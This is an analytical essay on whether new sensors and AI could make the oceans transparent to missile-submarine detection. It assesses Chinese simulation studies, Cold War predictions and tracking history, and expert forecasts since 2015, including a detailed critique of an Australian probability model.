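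*Probabilistic perception-based TS-DQN decision-making for autonomous USV submarine search* reports that a single drone boat found the submarine 39% of the time. According to the abstract, this was 18 times better than the next-best algorithm, which must therefore have failed in nearly every run.

Studies in this field normally assume some initial knowledge of the submarine's position. *On Influencing Factors of Anti-submarine Effectiveness of Sonar Buoys* (Liu and Nian, 2025), published in the same journal as Meng's study, begins by using prior intelligence to estimate where the submarine is likely to be. This is a sensible way to model helicopters, which usually investigate a contact rather than sweep an ocean. But a high success rate in such a model does not cover the longest part of a hunt for missile submarines, which is finding their approximate position.

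In RUSI's *Chinese Submarine Warfare* (2025), Edward Black, a Royal Navy commander, and Sidharth Kaushal accept the simulation as support for the idea of using AI with layers of sensors, but not as proof that China has such a system. Besides data on targets' sounds, the system would need many linked sensors, as well as suitable processors and underwater communications. Black and Kaushal point out that we can't infer from the reports that China has developed and tested this equipment.

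They also expect the method to work mainly in waters that China already controls and at chokepoints, because it needs so much equipment in place. Submarines could still fire from waters with fewer sensors, such as those where American missile submarines patrol. The 95% figure, if it is right, therefore applies first to attack submarines that come close to China. Even if China could achieve that rate everywhere, it would have only a 60% chance of locating every one of ten missile submarines, assuming independent results.

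An institute that works on helicopters has an interest in showing that helicopters can find submarines. Black and Kaushal presume that the Chinese government approved the articles about the study, and read them as a message that China's nearby waters will eventually be impossible to enter. DW raises the possibility of psychological warfare. But Stefanick warns against treating Chinese technical papers as statements of naval policy, and in this one, engineers may just be reporting their work. A motive to exaggerate also doesn't make the simulation wrong. The study is reasonable evidence that AI can direct a search well once the sensors are in place, but almost none that China can find missile submarines in the open ocean.

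### A magnetic detector and a missing web page

In June 2017, the Chinese Academy of Sciences announced a superconducting magnetic detector made of several sensors, according to The Strategist's *Prospects for game-changers in submarine-detection technology*. Technical experts thought it could help to find submarines, and one estimated a range of six kilometres or more. That figure, the best known, was an outsider's estimate, not the result of a trial against a submarine. At that distance, background noise can be about ten times stronger than the hull's magnetic signal (see the earlier section on magnetism). The Strategist describes the reports as unverified.

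The announcement later disappeared from the web. Someone may have removed it because it revealed a real secret or because it promised too much, but the deletion alone is not enough to tell which.

In April 2025, Chinese researchers published tests of a quantum magnetometer carried by a drone. Horowitz thinks that using it to track submarines would require a huge network of sensors in places such as the Taiwan Strait. The tests are a slight hint that the 2017 detector had not solved the problem, because a solution would have left less need for them. But the two instruments may have different purposes.

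### How much silence tells us

The value of a piece of evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the claim's odds before the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after it, so a ratio near 1 barely changes them.

Someone might give a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19, to the claim that a certain navy can secretly locate all of a rival's missile submarines. All the probabilities in the table are illustrative.

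| Evidence | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | The 5% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The navy says nothing | 98% | 90% | 1.09 | 5.4% |
| The navy says it can find them | 2% | 10% | 0.2 | 1.0% |
| No sign of a new sensor network, if the method needs one | 5% | 99% | 0.05 | 0.3% |
| No sign of a new sensor network, if the method needs only new software | 99% | 99% | 1 | 5% |

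In the first row, we assume that a navy able to find the submarines would almost always hide it, since the rival could otherwise change its patrols or fix its boats. A navy that can't find them usually has nothing to announce, so silence is very likely either way. In the second row, a public boast is evidence against the claim, because a navy loses less by bluffing than by giving away a real advantage.

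A successful navy might instead want to frighten its rival. Suppose it would boast 20% of the time, while an unsuccessful one would still boast 10% of the time. A boast would then double the odds of a breakthrough, and silence would lower the probability from 5% to about 4.5%. Silence has little effect under either assumption, but a boast now raises the odds instead of lowering them.

### Could an ocean-wide system stay secret?

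Many people doubt that a country could hide a system able to search whole oceans. Factory workers, crews and repair yard staff would all know something about the 38,500 sensors in the honeycomb network described earlier. Countries will probably use new detection methods near home first, so Stefanick expects American intelligence agencies to have a chance to study Russian and Chinese progress.

Intelligence agencies might keep what they learn secret, though, so the public could find out much later. Smaller projects can stay hidden for years, as Russia's purchases of Western equipment for its Harmony network did. But even at $100,000 per sensor, the ocean network would cost nearly 80 times as much as those purchases.

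This argument fails if the breakthrough is in software. Kaushal argued in Breaking Defense's *Transparent Sea* (2024) that submarine hunters have enough good sensors but collect more data, and messier data, than people can sort through. A navy could install a better program on computers ashore or inside its ships, and no satellite would detect the change. That is why the last row of the table has a likelihood ratio of 1.

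Suppose someone assigns a 2.5% chance to a breakthrough that needs new sensors and a 2.5% chance to one that needs only software. If they saw no new sensor network, their total estimate would fall from 5% to about 2.7%, nearly all of it for the software breakthrough. The absence of a visible network is therefore useful evidence against a secret breakthrough, but it can't rule one out.

Software can analyse only what existing sensors record. As the calculations on machine learning showed, software can gain only a few decibels in steady noise over a good search for narrow tones, so the navy would still need sensors fairly close to the submarines. The Strategist notes that parts of SOSUS still operate, but that the system covers limited areas and needs substantial modernisation to detect today's quiet submarines.

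A hidden software breakthrough is much more plausible for the United States and Japan, which have sensors near China's exits to the Pacific, than for China in the middle of the Pacific. China would first have to put sensors there, and outsiders could see that.

### What people with access to secrets can say

Some authors know more than they can publish because their jobs give them access to classified information. In the United States, current officials and many former ones have to submit writing about their work for review before publication. They can explain the physics, analyse open sources and argue about policy, but they can't reveal a secret detection range and generally can't confirm one that has leaked.

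Paul Schmitt of the US Naval War College told DW that AI could improve submarine hunting, but that a fully networked, AI-controlled system seemed optimistic for now. Schmitt added that these views did not necessarily represent those of the college or the Navy. Black and Kaushal's article carries a similar disclaimer. Readers cannot tell whether such authors are drawing on secret knowledge or only on public sources.

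Secrecy rules may also distort the published debate. A security reviewer has little reason to remove a general statement that American missile submarines are safe, but would certainly remove a description of how the Navy followed a Chinese one. The public may therefore hear too much reassurance about American submarines and too little about the weaknesses of Chinese ones. For this reason, an author's access to secrets adds less to an argument than it might seem to, and calculations that others can check deserve more weight.

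Authors who use only open sources can miss secret programmes. Horowitz, for example, bases the judgement that Transparent Ocean is still at an early stage partly on sources that cite work by a university and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. A secret military programme would not appear in those sources. Horowitz acknowledges that public information is limited and calls the conclusions "necessarily tentative".

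### When a belief can't be refuted

People have long feared that some invention would expose American missile submarines, and The Strategist calls this fear "persistent and partially unfalsifiable". Someone who holds it can explain away any evidence. They can take a navy's silence as a sign that it is hiding a success, its denial as a lie, and a research institute's announced breakthrough as proof that the secret version is even better.

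Silence and a public claim by the navy can't both be evidence of a secret breakthrough. If silence makes a breakthrough more likely, a public claim must make it less likely, because the probabilities of silence and of a claim add up to 100% whether or not there has been a breakthrough.

The belief that submarines are invisible can become just as hard to refute. The Strategist notes that it became "politically unassailable" after the Cold War. A skilled follower would go unnoticed, but a government that has never noticed anyone following its submarines may still take this as proof of their stealth. The United States kept some of its own Cold War successes secret so that the Soviet Union would not learn its submarines could be followed.

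A claim about a secret breakthrough can be tested if it specifies a country, a target, a date and a method. For example, "By 2035, China will be able to locate every American missile submarine on patrol by its magnetic field" can be tested because the strength of a hull's field limits how far apart the sensors can be, and someone would have to install them. "Somebody may already have a way" can't be refuted, and even if it is true, a government can't use it to decide which weakness to fix or how much to spend on fixing it.

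## Cold War predictions and what happened

Several Cold War predictions gave dates by which the oceans would become transparent. Those dates passed, and as far as the open record shows, nobody learned to find American missile submarines. Sceptics treat this as a reason to doubt newer predictions. In the same decades, however, the US Navy was following Soviet missile submarines, which hardly anyone had publicly predicted.

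### Predictions on both sides

The United States first sent missile submarines to sea in 1960, and its officials soon began to worry about a breakthrough in finding them (Mendenhall 2018, *Fluid Foundations*). Other predictions appear in *A Possible Change in Soviet Views on the Prospects for Anti-Submarine Warfare* (McConnell 1985), *The U.S. Submarine Fleet* (Fossedal 1985), and *The Third Battle* (Cote 2000), a history of the US Navy's contest with Soviet submarines. To keep the count fair, the table also includes predictions about quieting and about submarines staying hidden.

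| Who | Year | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Morse, US Navy research chief | 1965 | The Soviet Union will make its noisy submarines quieter, step by step | It did, mostly after 1975 |
| Captain Shatrov, Soviet navy | 1972 | New generations of submarines will also operate undetected | Wrong for many Soviet boats of the 1970s |
| Soviet writers, as McConnell read them | 1982 | A breakthrough in detection, perhaps from space, by the end of 1985 | No public sign of one |
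| Lowell Wood, laser researcher at Lawrence Livermore | By 1985 | Submarines visible possibly by 1990, probably by 1995 | No public sign of it |
| A Russian official | 1992 | Radar and optical sensors in space will make the oceans transparent in five to ten years | No public sign of it |

McConnell, an analyst at the Center for Naval Analyses, inferred the 1985 date from Soviet writing about the United States. Soviet authors seldom wrote openly about their own forces, so he treated their claims about American plans as descriptions of Soviet ones. In 1980 Henry Trofimenko, of a Moscow institute that studied the United States, wrote that there was no especially efficient way to hunt submarines "at the current stage or in the near future". McConnell took that phrase as code for the five-year plan ending in 1985. Two years later Trofimenko's colleague G. M. Sturua wrote that the United States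 was approaching effective weapons against missile submarines, and McConnell concluded that the Soviet breakthrough was ahead of schedule.

Sturua may have meant just what the article said. By 1982 the US Navy was developing plans to attack Soviet missile submarines in their home waters. If so, Sturua's warning about Soviet submarines was fairly accurate, and McConnell misread it as a warning about American submarines, which was false.

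McConnell also shows that Soviet statements about submarine vulnerability changed with the fleet Moscow was building. In the late 1950s, when only the Soviet navy had ballistic missiles at sea, Soviet writers stressed the submarine's "great invulnerability". By 1963, as the number of American boats grew, they mocked Western talk of invisibility. In the early 1970s, when a new Soviet class was about to enter service, they again described submarines as nearly invulnerable.

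### The scare over radar satellites

Much of the alarm in the 1980s concerned synthetic aperture radar, which the Soviet Union was testing from aircraft and from its Salyut 7 space station. Fossedal, writing for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, reported that the radar had repeatedly tracked Soviet missile submarines about 90 metres down. Robert Jastrow, a physicist at Dartmouth College, called the exposure of American submarines "a question of when, not if".

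American agencies disagreed about the tests. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, reported that the tests had succeeded. Edward Harper, technical director of the Navy's programme to keep its missile submarines secure, told a Senate committee in 1984 that such radars could not detect submarines, though censors cut part of that sentence from the public record. The CIA disagreed, and Robert Gates, one of its senior officials, answered "No" when a senator asked whether American strategy should assume that the submarines were relatively immune from attack.

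Even a successful test would have proved little about whether the radar could find a submarine whose location was unknown. The Soviet navy knew where its own submarines were, so the radar's operators could look for a wake in the right place.

Doubters expected the radar to produce too many false alarms. Fossedal replied that ten false alarms for every real submarine would only raise the number of warheads needed against 15 to 20 boats from about 60 to 300. The correct figure is about 660, because there would be eleven contacts to attack for each boat instead of one, but that would still have been only 5% of an arsenal of 13,000 warheads. A submarine at 5 knots moves less than five kilometres during a half-hour missile flight, so a nuclear warhead aimed at a fresh contact might well have destroyed the submarine.

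The weak point is the assumption that the radar would produce only ten false alarms per boat. With 20 boats at sea, that allows 200 false contacts in the whole patrol area, or one per 50,000 square kilometres if the area covered ten million square kilometres. Fossedal offered no measurement to show that the radar could achieve such a low rate, and Stefanick found no public evidence four decades later that it could.

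Many of the people in this dispute had a stake in the answer. Fossedal wanted the United States to speed up work on missile defence and modernise its bombers and land-based missiles, and a vulnerable submarine fleet would strengthen the case for both. Wood and Jastrow also supported missile defence. Harper, on the other side, was vouching for the Navy's own submarines. Fossedal reasonably complained that even independent intelligence studies often depended on the Navy for their raw data, but the Navy's judgement has proved more accurate.

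At least one warning was right about the technology. Roger Speed, a consultant to the US Navy, calculated that Soviet ships towing long lines of microphones could locate American missile submarines, according to The National Interest's *Are U.S. Navy Ballistic Missile Submarines In Big Trouble?* (2019). Sound did expose missile submarines during the Cold War, but most of those submarines were Soviet.

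### Heard from across the Atlantic

The first American and Soviet nuclear submarines were extremely loud because their builders mounted the machinery directly on the hull. In 1961, according to *The Third Battle*, seabed arrays off the American east coast tracked the missile submarine USS *George Washington* all the way to Britain. In July 1962, an array off Barbados detected a Soviet nuclear submarine more than 6,000 kilometres away as it crossed the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain.

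Early American submarines were easy to hear too, but the United States owned the listening arrays, and the Soviet Union had nothing as good. The US Navy could also practise detecting its own submarines, find out what made them detectable and fix it. In the early 1960s American builders began to quiet new attack submarines by mounting their machinery on flexible rafts. The Soviet Union meanwhile built 55 first-generation nuclear submarines, including eight ballistic-missile submarines. All 55 had two reactors and two fast-turning propellers.

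In 1964 Congressman Robert Sikes told Rear Admiral E. B. Hooper that if the Navy was really so good at hunting submarines, "our Polaris submarine would be jeopardized." Hooper answered that the situation was not symmetrical and that geography greatly favoured the United States. Soviet submarines bound for the Atlantic had to pass through gaps that American arrays could cover.

The Navy had 22 SOSUS installations by 1974 and 36 by 1981, but their coverage was never complete. In October 1962 five Soviet submarines sailed from the Arctic to the Caribbean, and nobody detected them until they met the American ships blockading Cuba.

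### An attack submarine behind every boat

*The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy* (Ford and Rosenberg, 2005) describes how the Navy combined its sources. Satellites could detect a Soviet missile submarine leaving port and returning. In between, most of the information came from sound picked up by seabed arrays and by long lines of microphones towed behind ships. Analysts added intercepted radio signals and sightings, and passed the combined picture to commanders in close to real time.

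Admiral Jeremiah's recollection, quoted earlier, comes from this article. In a 2000 interview, he said that the Pacific Fleet's intelligence officer could identify Soviet submarines by hull number and account for each one, "in port or at sea." If an American attack submarine trailed each boat at sea, as he recalled, that amounted to strategic transparency, at least for Soviet boats in the Pacific.

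There are reasons to be careful with the claim, which is untested and covers only one ocean. Ford and Rosenberg's article grew out of an official Navy study, and the Navy's war college published a version of Cote's history. According to the Naval Submarine League, the Navy also sponsored research into the same contest to explain its own success. Mendenhall notes that even the most optimistic assessments do not conclude that the United States could have targeted Soviet boats with enough certainty to make a first strike attractive. There is strong evidence that the Navy regularly tracked Soviet boats, but much weaker evidence that it could have destroyed the whole force.

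In a 1982 estimate, US intelligence judged that the Soviet navy could not detect American missile submarines in the open ocean, or keep contact with one it met by chance. The six-day trail claimed for K-147 would be an exception, if it happened.

The Soviet Union learned more from a spy, John Walker, a US Navy warrant officer who sold it secrets from 1967 to 1985. Walker's ring allegedly revealed thousands of past positions of American submarines, and the United States did not know of this weakness for about 18 years. The old positions were no use for an attack, but Moscow may have used them to decide which waters to search.

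### Quieter boats and protected waters

Morse told Congress in 1965 that the United States had quieted its submarines through many small improvements, with "no secrets or no real magic", and that the Soviet Union would eventually make the same improvements. By the estimates cited earlier, Soviet boats became 30 decibels quieter between 1975 and 1988. Walker's information about SOSUS may have sped this up. In 1985 Navy Secretary John Lehman warned that the American lead in acoustic detection had shrunk from perhaps 15 years to five at most. Cote calls the years from 1960 to 1980 the "Happy Time" of American submarine hunting and the following decade one of "Acoustic Parity".

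The Soviet Union also found a way to keep its missile submarines away from the American arrays. The Delta class, introduced in the early 1970s, carried missiles that could reach the United States from Arctic waters, so the boats no longer had to pass through the gap between Greenland and Britain. Admiral James Watkins, then head of the US Navy, expected the Soviet Union to keep its missile submarines under the ice as a reserve, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1985).

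American intelligence expected that defending the bastions and the surrounding northern seas would occupy virtually all of the Soviet Northern and Pacific Fleets in a war, including perhaps two-thirds of the attack submarines. Some missile submarines still patrolled outside the bastions. In the summer of 1983, after NATO began preparing to station new missiles in Europe, the Soviet Union sent unprecedented numbers of them to patrol off both American coasts, where the US Navy had another chance to follow them.

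Tracking continued after the first quiet submarines appeared. Jeremiah commanded the Pacific Fleet from 1987 to 1990, well into the period of parity. Submarines serve for decades, so a navy that learns to build quiet ones still has to operate its older, loud ones for years.

### Did the Soviet navy know?

The Soviet case only partly supports a point often made by people who expect transparent oceans, that a fleet can be exposed without knowing it. Moscow probably didn't know how often, or for how long, the Americans were following each boat, but it certainly knew they were trying. Soviet writers complained in 1982 that American attack submarines were getting to know the Barents Sea.

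*U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security* (Perse, 1986) suggests that statements by US officials between 1970 and 1985 may also have encouraged the Soviet Union to expect attacks on its missile submarines. Lehman said publicly in 1985 that American submarines would attack them "in the first five minutes of the war". According to Ford and Rosenberg, the Navy publicised surges of attack submarines towards Soviet waters and reportedly rehearsed sinkings under the polar ice. The Navy wanted Moscow to conclude that it would lose a war at sea, and a completely secret advantage could not have achieved that.

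The public could therefore have known that Soviet submarines were in danger, but not how good the tracking was. That information came out only after the Cold War, too late to help anyone judge the forecasts of the time.

### What past failures say about new predictions

Sceptics argue that the latest forecasts of transparent oceans are probably wrong, because forecasters have been making them for half a century and have been wrong every time. This is a good reason to discount a forecast that rests mainly on its author's confidence, as Jastrow's did. But the failed forecasts show only that the forecasters were unreliable, not that submarines are safe.

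The safety record of the American boats is better evidence, though it proves less than it seems to. Laplace's rule of succession estimates how likely an unbroken run is to continue when nothing else is known. After n safe years, the chance of k more is (n + 1)/(n + k + 1). American missile submarines have been at sea for 66 years, which gives a 77% chance of another 20 safe years and a 23% chance of exposure during that time, far too high for a government to ignore. Evidence about physics and engineering can justify a lower figure than the record alone does.

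The rule also fails if the record is wrong. A Soviet planner who applied it in 1972, after about 12 years without a known exposure, would have put the chance of another safe year at 93%, even though American arrays had been detecting Soviet nuclear submarines for a decade.

Mendenhall argues that the sea's opacity depends on technology and so cannot be permanent. Climate research now funds many more ocean sensors, maps of the seabed have improved, and networks of underwater drones might detect and locate a submarine in one step, which SOSUS could not do. Neither the failure of satellite radar in the 1980s nor the novelty of these technologies is evidence of whether they will work. Judging each one requires a detection range and a false-alarm rate. Sanchez reaches a sceptical conclusion by examining what each technology can do rather than by counting past mistakes.

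Some of the predictions may also have failed because navies acted on them. The Strategist, citing Cote, notes that detection technology from the end of the Cold War led directly to countermeasures that kept American missile submarines safe. In that case, the submarines stayed hidden partly because people worried about detection, and a government that stopped worrying could not expect the same result.

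Soviet submarines were louder than those of the Soviet Union's rival and had to pass the rival's sensors to reach the open ocean. That describes China today much better than the United States, Britain or France, so the Soviet experience is a better guide to China's fleet than to theirs. But Chinese missile submarines can stay in home waters, as Soviet ones did from the 1970s onwards.

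## Expert forecasts since 2015

Forecasts published since 2015 range from the oceans becoming transparent in the 2030s to missile submarines staying safe beyond 2045. Forecasters disagree about technology and mean different things by "transparent". Some predict only that sensors will detect more submarines, while others ask whether an enemy could destroy a whole fleet.

### The forecasts in order

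Press coverage made Clark's 2015 study sound broader than it was. Breaking Defense wrote that the oceans were "getting more transparent" and submarines "much easier to detect". Clark expected new detection methods to endanger crewed submarines mainly near enemy coasts, where navies would come to rely more on drones. Attack submarines operate in those waters, while missile submarines can stay thousands of kilometres away.

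Richard (2016), the US Navy's director of undersea warfare, dismissed the idea of transparent oceans in *The Mirage of A Transparent Ocean*, writing that it had been "the next big thing" for decades.

A project at the Australian National University then produced opposite conclusions. In September 2019, the naval scholar Norman Friedman judged missile submarines "likely to become less vulnerable in the future". Experts were divided in a collection of essays published in February 2020. Three months later, *Transparent Oceans?* (Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, 2020) concluded that the oceans would probably become transparent by the 2050s.

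The table also includes forecasts from earlier sections.

| Forecast | Claim | Date | Whose submarines | Sense of "transparent" | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark, 2015 | Coastal waters will become far more dangerous | None | Crewed submarines, mainly near enemy coasts | Local | Physics and past contests |
| Richard, 2016 | A transparent ocean is a mirage | None | All | General | Decades of unfulfilled expectations |
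| Mendenhall, 2018 | The sea will not stay opaque for ever | None | All | Strategic | History and new ocean sensors |
| Friedman, 2019 | Missile submarines will probably become less vulnerable | Around the 2030s | All | Finding and tracking | Better knowledge of where to hide |
| Bradbury and colleagues, 2020 | 80% chance of transparent oceans | 2050s | All | Detection only | Expert judgements combined by software |
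| Baker, 2024 | Drone swarms will find and stalk missile submarines | None | All | Following boats | Trends in drones and AI |
| Stupples, 2025 | Oceans "may" become transparent | 2030s | All | Detection and location | Trends in sensors, drones and AI |
| Stefanick, 2025 | Missile submarines remain reliable second-strike forces | 2045 and beyond | American, Russian, Chinese | Strategic | Search theory and physics |
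| Sanchez, 2026 | A threat is highly unlikely | "Coming decades" | Those that can survive today | Strategic | Estimates for each technology |
| Jones and Victor for Brookings, 2026 | Physics keeps the seas far from transparent | "For now" | All | General | Physics, especially of communication |

Four of the ten forecasts have no date, which makes them hard to prove wrong. Those by Bradbury and colleagues, Stupples, and Stefanick are the easiest to test because they have the clearest dates.

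### How the Australian group reached 80%

The nine authors and four other participants met for two days in May 2019. They came from fields such as marine science, nuclear physics, engineering and national security. To combine their judgements, they used Intelfuze, a program for intelligence analysts. One of the authors, Thomas Vacca, worked for the company behind it. Intelfuze uses subjective logic, a kind of probability calculation that pairs each probability with a number for how certain it is.

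The group broke the question of transparency into ten smaller ones, such as whether batteries would improve enough to power a dense network of sensors. Each had two possible answers, both starting at a probability of 50%. The group then linked the questions in a tree. For example, the 75% link from underwater communication to drones means that if communication becomes good enough for the network, drones have a 75% chance of doing so too.

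| If this succeeds | It supports | Strength of each link |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Drones, ocean sensors | 90% |
| New kinds of sensor | Ocean sensors | 90% |
| Underwater communication | Drones | 75% |
| Batteries | Drones, ocean sensors | 75% |
| Computer models of the ocean | Ocean sensors, use of geography | 75% |
| Drones | Combined sensor network | 75% |
| Ocean sensors | Combined sensor network | 75% |
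| Combined sensor network | Transparent oceans | 90% |
| Use of geography | Transparent oceans | 90% |
| Counter-detection (better ways to hide submarines) | Oceans that stay opaque | 75% |

In general, the group gave 90% links to fields that had advanced quickly without slowing down, and 75% links to fields that had advanced steadily but without dramatic discoveries. The numbers therefore partly reflect how fast a field is moving, not only how much it helps to find submarines. Computing has advanced very quickly, but in steady noise it can gain only a few decibels over a good conventional sonar search.

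Next, the group added evidence from 16 publications, rating each on how reliable it was and how strongly it supported an answer. The group usually rated peer-reviewed papers 95% reliable, while it rated think-tank papers and magazine articles, including one in *Wired*, 85% reliable.

The 16 publications produced 29 ratings, of which 27 favoured transparency. Two think-tank papers accounted for 13 of the 29. Eight came from Clark's study and five from David Hambling's *The Inescapable Net* (2016), a paper on submarine-hunting drones for the British American Security Information Council.

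Some of the evidence had little to do with submarines. One paper used DNA in seawater to detect sharks, and another, by co-author Scott Bainbridge, was about detecting traces of hydrocarbons. The group inferred from each a 90% chance that new kinds of sensor could detect the next generation of quiet submarines. Such papers show that chemical and biological instruments are very sensitive, but a trace drifts with the current and remains after the submarine has left, so at best it shows where the submarine used to be.

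### What the 80% measures

The group ran the model four times.

| Assumption | Chance of transparent oceans | Intelfuze's certainty |
|---|---|---|
| All factors included | 80% | 79% |
| Searchers gain nothing from geography | 71% | 70% |
| No progress in hiding submarines | 88% | 77% |
| Neither | 83% | 65% |

The report's main conclusion comes from the 80% and 88% figures, which are "likely" and "very likely" on the group's scale. But Bradbury and colleagues intended the 71% figure for an adversary looking for Western submarines, because the West has had better geography for detection. The result for American, British and French submarines was therefore only "somewhat likely", unless those countries stopped making them stealthier.

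All four figures concern detection. The group called an ocean transparent if sensors could detect large, unusual objects in it, such as submarines. None of the ten questions is about whether an enemy could identify a missile submarine, follow it or attack every boat at once. A network that covered the whole ocean in real time would also do much of the tracking, but the report gives no detection range, number of sensors or false-alarm rate for such a network.

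The report also describes the sea as "vast, homogeneous and static" compared with a submarine. Submarines are much harder to find than that description implies, because changing noise, currents and internal waves hide them and cause false alarms.

### How much depends on the group's judgements

In a simplified calculation, the choice between "likely" (75%) and "very likely" (90%) can move the probability of transparency from 50% to 96%. The calculation starts from even odds and treats the three links that lead directly to the final answer as independent evidence. A 90% link corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, and a 75% link to 3 to 1. If the counter-detection link, which counts against transparency, is 75% and the other two are 90%, the odds of transparency are 9 × 9 ÷ 3, or 27 to 1, which is 96%. If counter-detection is 90% and the other two are 75%, the odds are 3 × 3 ÷ 9, or 1 to 1, which is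 50%. Intelfuze uses a different calculation, but it depends on the same choices.

The group's starting probability of 50% was also a judgement. It chose that figure because it had no prior information, but by 2020 American missile submarines had been at sea for 60 years. Laplace's rule, explained in the previous section, would give a 33% chance of exposure in the next 30 years. Moving from 50% to 80% multiplies the odds by four, and the same increase in odds would raise 33% to about 66%.

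The tree also counts each advance in favour of transparency, although a sensor network would need most of them together. Excellent sensors are of little use if the drones carrying them run out of power or cannot communicate. Suppose that computing, communication, batteries, ocean models and new sensors each have an 80% chance of improving enough, and that a state has an 80% chance of combining them. If these chances are independent, the chance that all six succeed is only 26%. That is probably too low, because progress in one field often helps the others, but the chance can't be higher than 80%.

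Friedman and Bradbury's group both expected people to learn more about the ocean, but they disagreed partly about what effect this would have. Bradbury and colleagues thought it would make sensors more effective, while Friedman thought it would help submarines find good hiding places. Making the link from geography to transparency neutral lowered the figure to 71%, so reversing the link, as Friedman's view implies, should lower it further.

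The group concluded that the task of hiding submarines "may be insuperable", because progress in counter-detection lowered the chance of transparency only from 88% to 80%. But the group had given counter-detection one 75% link against two 90% links, so the small effect is largely a result of its assumptions.

Williams, a co-author, acknowledges this kind of problem in *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (2020), calling the model "inherently subjective" and expecting new evidence to change it. Williams considers this a strength, because anyone can replace a number they dispute. That is fair, and the criticisms above are possible only because the group published its links and ratings. Still, the 80% summarises what one group believed in 2019 and 2020, and it deserves no more confidence than those judgements.

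### Why Stupples expects transparency in the 2030s

Stupples suggests that by the 2030s the oceans may become as transparent to sensors as the skies became to radar. Stupples argues mainly that AI will combine weak signals from many sources, including satellites, seabed cables, magnetometers and hundreds of cheap drone ships. Stupples also expects AI to learn how submarines behave and predict where they will go.

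Meteorologists, however, constantly measure the weather they forecast. A navy has few past tracks of foreign missile submarines to learn from, and their crews can vary their routes to avoid detection. The comparison with radar also fits coastal waters better than the open ocean. Ground radar detects aircraft out to a few hundred kilometres, which leaves much of the sky over the oceans uncovered.

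The most concrete evidence is Sea Hunter, an American drone ship that has tracked a diesel-electric submarine for extended periods without human intervention. This supports the idea that drones could follow submarines, but Stupples does not say who found the submarine, how noisy it was or whether it tried to escape. Other parts of the argument are subject to the limits on magnetometers and fibre-optic cables described earlier.

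Current drone programmes also make the date look early. O'Connor reports that Orca, a very large underwater drone for the US Navy, is about five years late. Manta Ray, another large American drone, should reach operational capacity around 2036. Fixed sensors could in principle be ready sooner. To finish a network of 38,500 sensors by the end of 2039, crews would have to install about eight a day from the start of 2027. A major power could do that, but there is no public sign that one has begun.

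Stupples calls the vision "technically ambitious" for now, but the article ends with the claim that the submarine "will no longer move unseen". The evidence supports the cautious assessment better than the closing claim.

### Why Stefanick expects at least 20 more years of safety

Stefanick argues that searchers will always have to pick a few submarines out of noise, jamming and decoys, and that algorithms can't remove this problem. Stefanick also expects new sensors to protect a country's own missile submarines near home before they threaten those of a distant rival.

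American submarines patrol too far from home to benefit much from such sensors. Stefanick still expects the next American class to operate largely without escorts well beyond the next two decades, but adds that this "cannot be taken for granted".

The forecast that each of the three countries will preserve "some level of survivable second-strike forces at sea" sets a fairly low bar. It would still be true if an enemy could destroy six of ten American boats. The forecast does not cover France or Britain, which has no such margin when only one of its boats is at sea.

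Stefanick's argument is strongest for a long crisis or war, in which the attacker would have to keep tracking submarines while the defender interfered. It is weaker for a surprise attack by hunters that have trailed their targets since peacetime and need to track them for only a few more hours. Even so, Stefanick's forecast is much better supported than Stupples's because it includes detection ranges and search times that others can check.

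### Where the forecasts really conflict

Many of the forecasts can be true together because they cover different waters or periods. Clark forecasts dangerous coasts and Seif a narrower "stealth margin" near chokepoints, while Stefanick's forecast that missile submarines will survive concerns other waters. Stefanick's 20-year forecast ends in 2045, while the Australian group looked at the 2050s.

The 80% forecast and the sceptical ones also predict different things. Horowitz and colleagues noted in 2019 that machine learning could in principle help locate submarines, but that a disarming strike needs the information in real time. If an enemy able to detect submarines had a one-in-eight chance of also being able to follow and destroy all of them, the 80% chance of detection would mean a 10% chance of strategic transparency, which is "very unlikely" on the Australian group's scale.

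The forecasts conflict most clearly over the 2030s. Stupples's "may" could mean a chance as low as 20%, but even that is hard to reconcile with Sanchez's "highly unlikely". Stupples relies partly on satellites and quantum magnetometers, which Sanchez rejects. They conflict less over China, because a summary of Sanchez's study limits the conclusion to submarine forces that can survive today, and China's noisier boats may not all qualify.

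Forecasters also disagree about chokepoints. Bradbury and colleagues expect them to matter less as the whole ocean becomes transparent, whereas Seif expects detection to improve at chokepoints without the rest of the ocean becoming transparent.

### Has opinion moved?

The table contains too few forecasts to show whether experts have become more sceptical about transparency since 2020. Three of the first five forecasts lean towards transparency, compared with two of the last five, but moving one forecast in each group to the other side would reverse that difference.

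No forecaster appears in the table twice, so the table can't show whether anyone changed their mind. Clark returned to the subject in 2023, but had already expected in 2015 that new technology would help submarines as well as their hunters. The Australian project published its conflicting conclusions within nine months, which suggests that much of the disagreement is between people rather than a change in opinion over time. Only a survey of the same specialists, repeated with the same question over several years, could show a real shift.

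The forecasts are not fully independent either. Clark discussed the Australian study with its authors, and more than a quarter of the study's ratings came from his 2015 paper. Among the sceptics, Stefanick and Jones belong to the same research centre at Brookings. Counting authors therefore overstates the evidence on both sides.

The recent sceptical work has better evidence behind it. Stefanick and Sanchez test particular technologies with physical estimates, while the Australian group mostly rated whole fields of research. That is a good reason to give the newer forecasts more weight, regardless of how many experts are on each side.

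### If AI speeds up research and manufacturing

The three forecasts with the clearest dates treat AI mainly as a way to analyse data and direct drones. AI might also design better sensors and run the factories that make them. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), the OpenAI paper mentioned earlier, considers AI's use in research, with a scenario in which undersea sensing advances ten times as fast by 2030.

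If AI sped up progress tenfold from the start of 2030, the 15 years of research that Stefanick's forecast allows between 2030 and 2045 would take 18 months. Sensors would reach their expected 2045 level in mid-2031 and their expected 2050 level at the start of 2032. Any forecast for the 2040s therefore depends partly on how much AI speeds up research.

It would be hard to adapt submarines to advances in sensing because each one serves for decades. In the scenario, the United States plans twelve Columbia-class boats, and before the last one first deploys, sensing science is already 50 years beyond the level expected at the end of that boat's service. Crews could get new decoys and software quickly, but they could not replace the hull as fast.

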